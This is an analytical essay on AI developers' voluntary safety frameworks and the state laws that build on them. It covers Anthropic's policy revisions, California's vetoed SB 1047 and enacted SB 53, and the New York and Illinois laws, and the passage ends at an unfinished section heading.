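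Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet its most demanding requirements alone. It cites a study in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable governments' hackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

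The argument about rivals depends on how they would respond to a pause. Suppose four developers each create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, or about 4 percent in total. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 3 percent. A pause raises the total risk only if it makes the other three, on average, more than a third more dangerous, perhaps because no careful competitor is pushing them to improve. That could happen, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

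Williams and Freund suggest that a pause might instead have made other companies and governments take the danger seriously, since a company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a warning. Karnofsky doubts this. He expects that pausing while the evidence is ambiguous would look like crying wolf, and that some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

Karnofsky's other objection to the old pledge is more persuasive. Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that one had could have forced the company to stop work for years. He felt enormous pressure to find that models were safe enough, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A penalty that a company imposes on itself for finding a danger discourages it from looking. One solution is to remove the penalty, and another is to have an outsider make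 the finding. Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports only under certain conditions, which its models did not yet meet in February 2026.

Critics saw the revision as proof that the promise had never been worth much. In his newsletter series *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". This exaggerates, since Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards and publish its risk reports, but he is right that it can change these promises too. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to think it was better to admit that a pause was unlikely than to retain a promise the company would break. They worry, however, that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return.

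### What "non-binding" means in practice

Anthropic broke no rules when it dropped the pledge. Under its policy, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not need the agreement of any regulator, customer or rival.

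The company has used this freedom often. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in less than three years. Many of the changes were improvements or clarifications, but two came at convenient times for the company. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. Two months later it released its first ASL-3 model. The promise would have required it to define the ASL-4 tests by then. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the change. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't come neatly grouped into levels, so the promise had added needless complexity.

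The other change took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by technically sophisticated employees. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting around the classifiers, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that threat. This may well be right, but the company changed the standard just before having to meet it, and no outsider had to approve the change.

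The roadmap that replaced some of Anthropic's old requirements included a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing the system's results with those of the outsiders. The goal was specific and the deadline was public, which is more than the chemical companies offered in the early years of Responsible Care. But as in Responsible Care, the company set its own target and judged whether it had met it.

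In the economists' models, firms promise less when a law becomes less likely. Anthropic's revision of its policy seems to fit, since the company listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. Karnofsky, however, denies that the company had only just realized that strong regulation was unlikely. He had been pressing for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. The political climate could also have contributed, because a company that expected a strict law soon would have had less reason to worry about rivals that ignored its example.

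A company can also hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to do something similar. The pause is evidence that dropping the pledge did not make the company indifferent to risk. But the pause covers only general release, while the old pledge also covered training, and Anthropic can end the pause at any time.

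### Prototype or substitute

The people who designed safety frameworks expected them to lead to laws. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, developed the idea with Karnofsky in 2023. In its first description of the policies, which Karnofsky quotes, METR called them "a first step toward stricter evals-based rules and norms", meaning rules based on tests of what models can do. It also foresaw that careful companies might slow down while others rushed ahead. METR said a careful company in that position could continue if it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, but should tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

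Looking back in 2026, Karnofsky describes the frameworks as a testbed for regulation, since a government could more easily require a safeguard that many companies had already adopted. He hoped that politicians who wanted strict rules would treat the voluntary ones as a minimum, and thought that if they didn't, the voluntary ones might be the best available. On this view, a framework could substitute for a law only if that law was unlikely to pass anyway.

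The best-known critics of self-regulation, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned within days. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that outside regulation was necessary, as Business Insider reported. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied that they did not accept this account of events and had commissioned an external review. Summers had told the Senate in 1998 that derivatives traders could protect themselves. In a talk, Toner also called for independent auditors so that companies would not be "grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop.

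Other critics feared that the frameworks would make legislation seem less urgent, which could happen even if companies kept every promise. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues give this concern some support, since broad but modest environmental programmes lowered people's support for strict rules.

The designers of safety frameworks were right that the frameworks would spread and that governments would copy them. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have one. CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the most demanding bills failed. But these laws copied the frameworks' form more than their ambitions. Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter who had earlier defended these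 policies wrote that they had always depended on turning into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely". Since California had already passed its law, the commenter presumably meant rules that could stop a dangerous model.

METR's expectation that a developer would raise a public alarm if its rivals forced it to continue unsafely has been less accurate. Anthropic never made such an announcement. It rewrote its policy before it reached the thresholds at which it might have had to, and it maintained that the risk from its models was still low.

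Toner and McCauley's warning fits the pause pledge, which Anthropic dropped under competitive pressure. It fits the ASL-3 safeguards less well, because Anthropic adopted them at some cost when no law required it to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, claimed after the revision that he had been right to call Anthropic's policy empty. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reasonably asked where he had said so beforehand.

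It is harder to tell whether the commitments made legislation less urgent. Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable models, but the Trump administration has opposed regulation mainly on the grounds that the US needs to compete with China and avoid red tape. It would probably have taken the same position without the commitments.

The administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos model gives the critics a better example. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026 because it could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House briefly considered a government review of such models before release, and a senior economic official spoke of releasing them only after they had been "proven safe". Its June order instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. Around the same time, three more developers signed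 testing agreements with the government. Their willingness may have made a compulsory review look unnecessary, although an administration this hostile to regulation might not have required one anyway.

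## California's SB 1047 and its veto in 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made some of the frontier developers' safety promises compulsory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill needed only his signature, so whether voluntary commitments stopped it depends largely on why he vetoed it.

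### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining one of these, if the retraining took a great deal of computing power and cost more than $10 million.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale that a model caused with little human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

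Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, much like the safety frameworks some companies already had. The protocol would have had to describe how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and carry out the protocol as written. The bill would have barred it from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

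The bill also required a developer to be able to halt training and shut down every copy of the model under its control. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance each year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the state's attorney general. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation harmed people or property, or created an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages.

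The bill resembled co-regulation because each company would still have written its own protocol. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, so the state could have used a careful company's standards against a careless competitor. But the court could also have considered whether the developer had faithfully followed its protocol, which would have given companies a reason to promise only what they were sure they could do.

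Lawmakers had weakened the bill in August, shortly before the final votes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes an earlier version, which would have created a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. The amendments removed that body, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that a nine-member board within an existing agency replaced it. The amendments also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and required reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties from a developer for unsafe practices unless they had caused harm or posed an imminent danger.

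### What the opponents argued

Most arguments against SB 1047 did not concern voluntary commitments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the US lead in technology. Google and Meta also wrote to him with concerns, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. A joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and that no amendment had changed this.

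Several California Democrats in Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected existing problems such as discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that it would discourage open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and modify them. Companies would stop releasing these models if they were liable for what others did with them, she wrote, and no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

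Wiener pointed out in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies in its possession, so it had no duty to shut down other people's copies of a model it had released openly. This answered the point about the off switch but not the one about liability. Eight House Democrats, including Lofgren, made a version of the liability argument in a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their claim that developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything users did.

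Lofgren also argued that the science was too immature. The bill, she wrote, would make companies follow voluntary guidance that industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet produced. She thought the standards were too undeveloped for a law to rely on, which is almost the opposite of saying that voluntary standards make a law unnecessary. Wiener replied that the companies' commitments in Seoul and a recent NIST draft showed that standards were emerging. He added that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act.

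The strongest appeal to voluntary commitments came from OpenAI. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August and copied to Newsom, OpenAI (2024) noted that the White House had secured commitments on safety and testing from leading developers. It claimed that these had reinforced its existing practices and helped to standardize safety work across the industry. It also mentioned its support for a bill in Congress to back the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body within NIST that tested advanced models. (The letter describes the commitments at one point as part of President Biden's executive order on AI, although the companies made them three months before he signed it.)

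These passages supported the letter's main argument, which was about who should regulate. OpenAI argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that differing state laws would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. It supported federal regulation of the same models and did not claim that its commitments made every law unnecessary. But Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill, so OpenAI's position would have left the voluntary commitments in place for the time being.

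Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing to the Assembly's speaker after the August amendments, also wanted California to defer to the federal government. They welcomed the amended bill's public reporting requirement but still opposed the bill. They based their case on the work of Congress and federal agencies and did not mention company promises.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic, which had published the first safety framework, cited the existence of such frameworks as a reason to legislate. In July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it would support SB 1047 only if lawmakers amended it. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that lawmakers had adopted many of its suggestions and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

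Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic saw benefits in the bill, which would require protocols similar to those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already used. Some other companies had no protocol or were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading claims about its own. Anthropic called the requirement to have a protocol and be honest about it a major improvement with very little downside.

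Like the cleaner firms in the economic models, Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a law that bound its competitors. But it also pointed out that no voluntary framework can by itself bind companies that have not adopted one or punish those that misdescribe theirs.

Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. In August 2024 it had written that the details of a protocol would be up to each company, but when it endorsed the successor law in 2025, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Both descriptions have some basis, because the bill let developers choose their tests but required annual audits and a way to shut models down.

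### Testing agreements on the day of the Senate vote

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. That same day, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release.

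The agreements came too late to affect the amendments or the Assembly's vote, and they did not stop the Senate from approving the bill. But Newsom had another month to decide, and an opponent of the bill could now tell him that a federal body would be testing the models of two leading developers without any state law.

The timing of the agreements is weak evidence that the companies were trying to forestall the bill. Anthropic signed its agreement after telling Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, so it is unlikely to have signed to defeat it. OpenAI had more to gain from a veto, but it had also been supporting the institute in Congress. Both companies had reasons to cooperate with a new federal testing body regardless of what California did.

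### What Newsom wrote

Newsom (2024) began his veto message with the industry's importance to California, which he described as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then mentioned the other AI bills he was signing, which dealt with current problems such as deepfakes and threats to privacy.

Newsom's first objection was that SB 1047 selected models by the cost and amount of computing needed to build them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". This was a real weakness, because a dangerous model that was cheap to train would have stayed outside the bill. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but could not have removed the $100 million minimum for newly trained models. But the obvious remedy, regulating more models, would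 have made the bill harder on small companies and innovation, the other concern in the same paragraph of his message.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The bill applied strict standards to a large model even when the model did only basic tasks. Judging risk by use suits a model that screens job applicants, because the danger comes from the decision it makes, but it is less suited to the risks SB 1047 addressed. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails, and its developer has to test for it before knowing who the customers will be.

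Newsom's third objection was that rules should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. As examples, he cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk analyses by California's agencies. He also recruited experts to help the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Citing the institute was the closest he came to mentioning a voluntary arrangement, since its guidance was not binding. But he cited its research as a basis for future rules and did not mention its agreements with the two companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance anyway.

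Newsom's veto message does not mention the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or any company's safety framework. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable". He also accepted that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. On that point he disagreed with OpenAI and Lofgren, but Lofgren still welcomed the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

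| Argument against the bill | Who made it | How Newsom treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments already promote safety | OpenAI, as a supporting point | He did not mention it |
| The federal government should regulate | OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo | He did not accept that California must wait |
| The bill would harm innovation | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Meta | He agreed, briefly |
| The bill would harm open models | Lofgren and other House Democrats | He did not mention it |
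| The science is not ready | Lofgren | He gave a similar reason |
| The threshold would miss smaller dangerous models | Neither OpenAI nor Lofgren in their letters | He made it his first objection |

### What the companies had already promised

Wiener's main answer to the companies was that they had already agreed to do what the bill required. In a press release preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he said the bill asked large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. His letter to Lofgren cited the commitments to the White House and in Seoul, and argued that the public should not have to rely on promises that nobody could enforce.

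This argument makes the companies' opposition look suspicious, because a law requiring the same tests would add little burden if they meant to keep their promises. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that some industry figures who had raised concerns about AI safety were dismissing those concerns as science fiction while they fought the bill.

But the supporters' claim that the bill only wrote down existing practice can also be used against it. If the largest developers already test their models, a law requiring it adds less protection, and a governor worried about innovation may wonder why he should take the political risk.

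One reply is that reliability matters a great deal when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to test. The chance that all five do so is only about 59 percent. If a law raised each developer's chance to 99 percent, the chance that all five comply would be about 95 percent. A law can therefore be valuable even if most companies would behave well without it, though it would achieve less if its tests missed the real dangers.

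The argument was also only partly true, because the companies had never promised to pay damages in California, report incidents to its attorney general within 72 hours or accept a yearly audit under state rules. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still dislike these additions, especially if it feared that a court would misjudge what counted as reasonable care. Supporters made the bill sound less demanding by describing only the duties that companies had already accepted, but this left out much of the reason to pass it.

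### How much the frameworks mattered

Both chambers passed SB 1047, and it would have become law without the veto. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

The timing gives little support to the idea that companies created frameworks to defeat SB 1047. They made the White House commitments in July 2023, before Wiener published his outline, and Anthropic's first framework appeared in the same month as the outline. Companies made the Seoul commitments while the legislature was considering the bill, but in response to an international summit. Wiener thought the bill had also influenced the companies. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said the debate had forced major developers to be specific about the protections they could offer.

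Newsom did not mention the frameworks, which is the best evidence that they were not his main reason for the veto. This isn't conclusive, because he might have found them reassuring but not wanted to defend the veto by praising the companies that benefited from it. Voters distrusted AI companies, and Wiener was ready to reply that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

There is also some reason to doubt that Newsom's veto message gave all his reasons. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. If Newsom mainly objected to the threshold, he could have asked for a different one. But governors often avoid negotiating over bills before the legislature passes them, and changing this bill to classify models by their use would have required rewriting it from the beginning.

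Lobbying explains the veto more convincingly than the frameworks do. The companies, investors and trade groups made the economic argument that Newsom used, and influential members of his own party helped them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Representative Ro Khanna in its letter to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill. KQED reports that she denied her opposition was connected to the possibility that Wiener would run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Whatever her motive, her opposition made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that Democrats had passed.

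Newsom also had reasons for a veto that didn't depend on lobbying. A governor answers for the state's economy, and he put the size of its AI industry near the top of his message. We can't tell how much of his concern came from the companies and how much was his own, because both favored a veto. Either the lobbying or his own concern could probably have led to a veto without the frameworks. At most, the voluntary commitments and the new testing agreements made the decision more comfortable by letting him believe that the largest developers would not go entirely unchecked in the meantime.

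SB 942, another California bill listed in Wiener's letter to Lofgren, offers a rough comparison. It required providers of generative AI to supply tools for detecting content their systems had made, which overlapped with the labelling promise in the White House commitments. Newsom signed it ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. The existing promise evidently did not stop him from approving a law on the same subject, though labelling is cheaper than preventing catastrophes and the bill met much less resistance. The next year he signed a narrower successor to SB 1047, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

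## State laws that make AI developers publish and follow safety frameworks

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. Several companies were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law codifies an existing practice. But it binds each company to its own framework instead of setting one for all of them.

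### From the veto to a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report on how to regulate these models. The group that wrote it, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the final version in June 2025. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the experts stressed that developers know more about the risks of their models than anyone else. They compared the situation to that of the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

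The experts wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and to report incidents. They also recommended independent evaluation and whistleblower protections. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, and mandatory disclosure would at least produce evidence for later rules.

Around the same time, Anthropic published a proposal for legislators called the Frontier Model Transparency Framework. It would have applied only to the largest developers and required them to disclose their safety practices. CSIS groups it with the undemanding Seoul commitments and finds it surprising that the proposal had no measures to protect models from theft. Senator Wiener's new bill had a similar design but also covered security, so it did not simply copy Anthropic's proposal.

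Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

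### How SB 53 works

Most of the law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. If one of these developers and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer" and has the most duties.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies have crossed the computing threshold. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that listed only three models above it in May 2026, all from OpenAI or xAI. But the law counts the computing used to refine a model as well as the computing used for initial training, and developers seldom publish the total, so the estimates may miss some models. Anthropic, which was not on that list, told legislators that the bill would govern it.

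A large developer must describe in its framework how it deals with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

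The law lists ten subjects for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights, and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use. But the law doesn't prescribe a threshold or a safeguard. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that a company may choose its own standards and methods but must then follow them. (Singer was a lead writer of the expert report.)

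A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

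Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Starting in 2027, the office will publish yearly summaries that don't name the companies.

The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. The expert report pointed out that a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the release could be left unprotected. SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty, so that employee would now be reporting a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. However, Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the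 Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that whistleblowers who sue can get only a court order and their legal fees.

A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework, or if it makes a prohibited false statement. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

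### What legislators removed

The bill was stronger in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. The Assembly committee lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | No duty, but developers disclose how they use outside evaluators |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
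| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The attorney general could issue regulations | The legislature must act, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries |
| False statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable at the time |
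| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |

SB 1047 would have required audits starting in 2026. Wiener's new bill did not mention them at first. Legislators added an audit requirement in July 2025, to take effect in 2030, but removed it before the final votes. The committee noted that audits matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

The loss of audits matters more because contractors also lost their whistleblower protection. An outsider hired to attack a model is one of the few people who could discover that a company's published account of its safeguards is wrong. The final version of SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire that person, and it doesn't protect them if they tell the state. The attorney general therefore depends mainly on what companies report, what their own employees reveal and what goes wrong in public. Most of the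 compulsory verification had been removed by the time Anthropic praised the bill for applying the principle of "trust but verify", which the expert group had endorsed.

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the minimum revenue of a "large" developer. If releasing a model a month early would earn a company $50 million, a single fine would hardly discourage it by itself, although several violations would cost more, and so would the bad publicity.

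Even after these cuts, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the revenue threshold because a small company can build a dangerous model. The expert report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model.

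This last objection was close to Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it would miss smaller models. SB 53 does little to answer that criticism, because it uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for rich companies. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that he had objected more to the burden of SB 1047's duties than to its choice of models, though he may also have valued the preparatory work his own experts had done.

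### New York follows California down, and Illinois goes further

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its bill. That version required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed too high a risk.

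Governor Kathy Hochul could negotiate changes before she signed. By the time she signed the act in December, it used California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic harm. It no longer banned the release of high-risk models or protected whistleblowers, and it made outside evaluation optional. In some respects, this was the opposite of what Singer and Phillips-Robins thought might happen after California acted. They thought supporters of the New York bill might gain, because they could argue that the state should at least match California. The act kept the 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027.

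CSIS suggests that California's law produced a "lock-in effect". Once one large state had settled on a version most of the industry could tolerate, legislators elsewhere moved towards it. A pending bill in Massachusetts also uses California's thresholds and leaves outside evaluation optional. California's law may have weakened New York's, but Hochul might have vetoed the stronger act without a milder example to follow.

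Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 shares many features with California's law, including a 15-day deadline for most incident reports, but it also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors must report any violations they find and can face penalties. CSIS worries that this could drive away the small groups of independent researchers who do much of the evaluation work. That concern is reasonable, but the law at least gives someone outside the company a duty to check whether the company followed its framework.

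Michigan legislators are considering compulsory audits too, in a Republican-sponsored bill that was still far from passing in mid-2026. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted versions of a different model, based on independent verification organizations.

### Did the frameworks prepare the law or limit it?

CSIS found that bills close to industry practice passed and more demanding ones failed, as one would expect if companies' frameworks made legislation easier to pass. Legislators had existing frameworks to copy, and could answer complaints about cost by pointing to companies that already did what the bill required. The California Senate approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, whereas nine senators had voted against the final version of SB 1047.

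The same finding could also mean that the voluntary frameworks set an upper limit on what legislators could require. Lawmakers in California and New York removed compulsory audits from their bills, and New York also removed a ban on releasing dangerous models. None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared includes the power to shut a model down, which was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Most of what remained was close to what companies already published.

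These readings are hard to separate, partly because a bill that copies existing practice usually also places a light burden on companies. Such bills pass more easily in any industry, so their success doesn't show that they passed because they resembled company frameworks. A better test is a light duty that companies had not already adopted, and reporting serious incidents to a state office is probably one. CSIS finds that incident reporting was common in legislation but not in the industry-backed proposals, and it survived in California, New York and Illinois. This suggests that the burden of a duty mattered at least as much as whether companies already performed it.

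Evidence that the frameworks limited the law should also include a statement from someone in authority that existing frameworks made audits or higher fines unnecessary. In their letter to the Assembly committee, the trade groups objected to fines, deadlines, the exposure of trade secrets and special whistleblower rules, but they didn't make that argument. One would expect the same complaints from an industry facing new costs, whether or not it had a voluntary code. Lobbying therefore explains the cuts more directly than the frameworks do.

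The frameworks did not end the industry's resistance either. Several developers already had frameworks, but Anthropic was the only major developer on the committee's list of SB 53 supporters.

The frameworks probably made a law more likely in California, because they gave Wiener a narrower bill to propose after the broader one had failed. They may also have made that bill a natural compromise. Illinois legislators still went beyond it by requiring audits. If the audits take effect as planned, other states will be able to copy them too, and the view that the frameworks set an upper limit on what laws require will look weaker.

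### A company can rewrite its own rule

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets it change the framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The developer does not need the state's approval, and the law sets no minimum level of safety for the new version. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did not require the company to keep that pledge.

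The 30-day period could let a company change a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point because it allows no such delay. A developer must still publish its risk summary by the time it releases a model, which makes it harder to hide a weaker safeguard completely.

Making promises enforceable may also discourage specific ones. Suppose one company promises that an outside team will spend 30 days trying to break each new model's safeguards, and another promises "appropriate testing". If the first allows only 20 days, it has broken its framework and may owe a fine. The second could test for three days and argue that this was appropriate. The first company therefore takes on more legal risk by being specific, even though it tested for longer. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*, which compares SB 53 with SB 1047, describes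 the duty as simply to develop and commit to a plan that the developer writes itself.

The existing frameworks are weak. SaferAI, an organization that assesses companies' risk management, gave the best developer a score of only 34 percent and rated every company's practices weak or very weak, according to CSIS. Even a law that made all of them follow their frameworks perfectly would leave large risks uncontrolled.

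The law improves on a purely voluntary system. A developer can't respond to competition by quietly withdrawing its framework, because the law requires it to have one that covers all ten subjects. The law also bans false statements, so a developer can't claim to follow its framework while ignoring it. The ban also covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk. A developer can defend a mistaken statement, however, by showing that it was honest and reasonable.

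Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises from year to year. If several companies weaken the same safeguard, legislators will have the dated texts and the companies' stated reasons, and could make the old version compulsory. They would have to pass a new law to do so, because California, unlike Congress in its 2008 law on infant products, gave no agency the power to make the industry's rules stricter. The state's technology department will be able to recommend changes starting in 2027, but only to which models and developers the law covers.

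### California's suit against OpenAI

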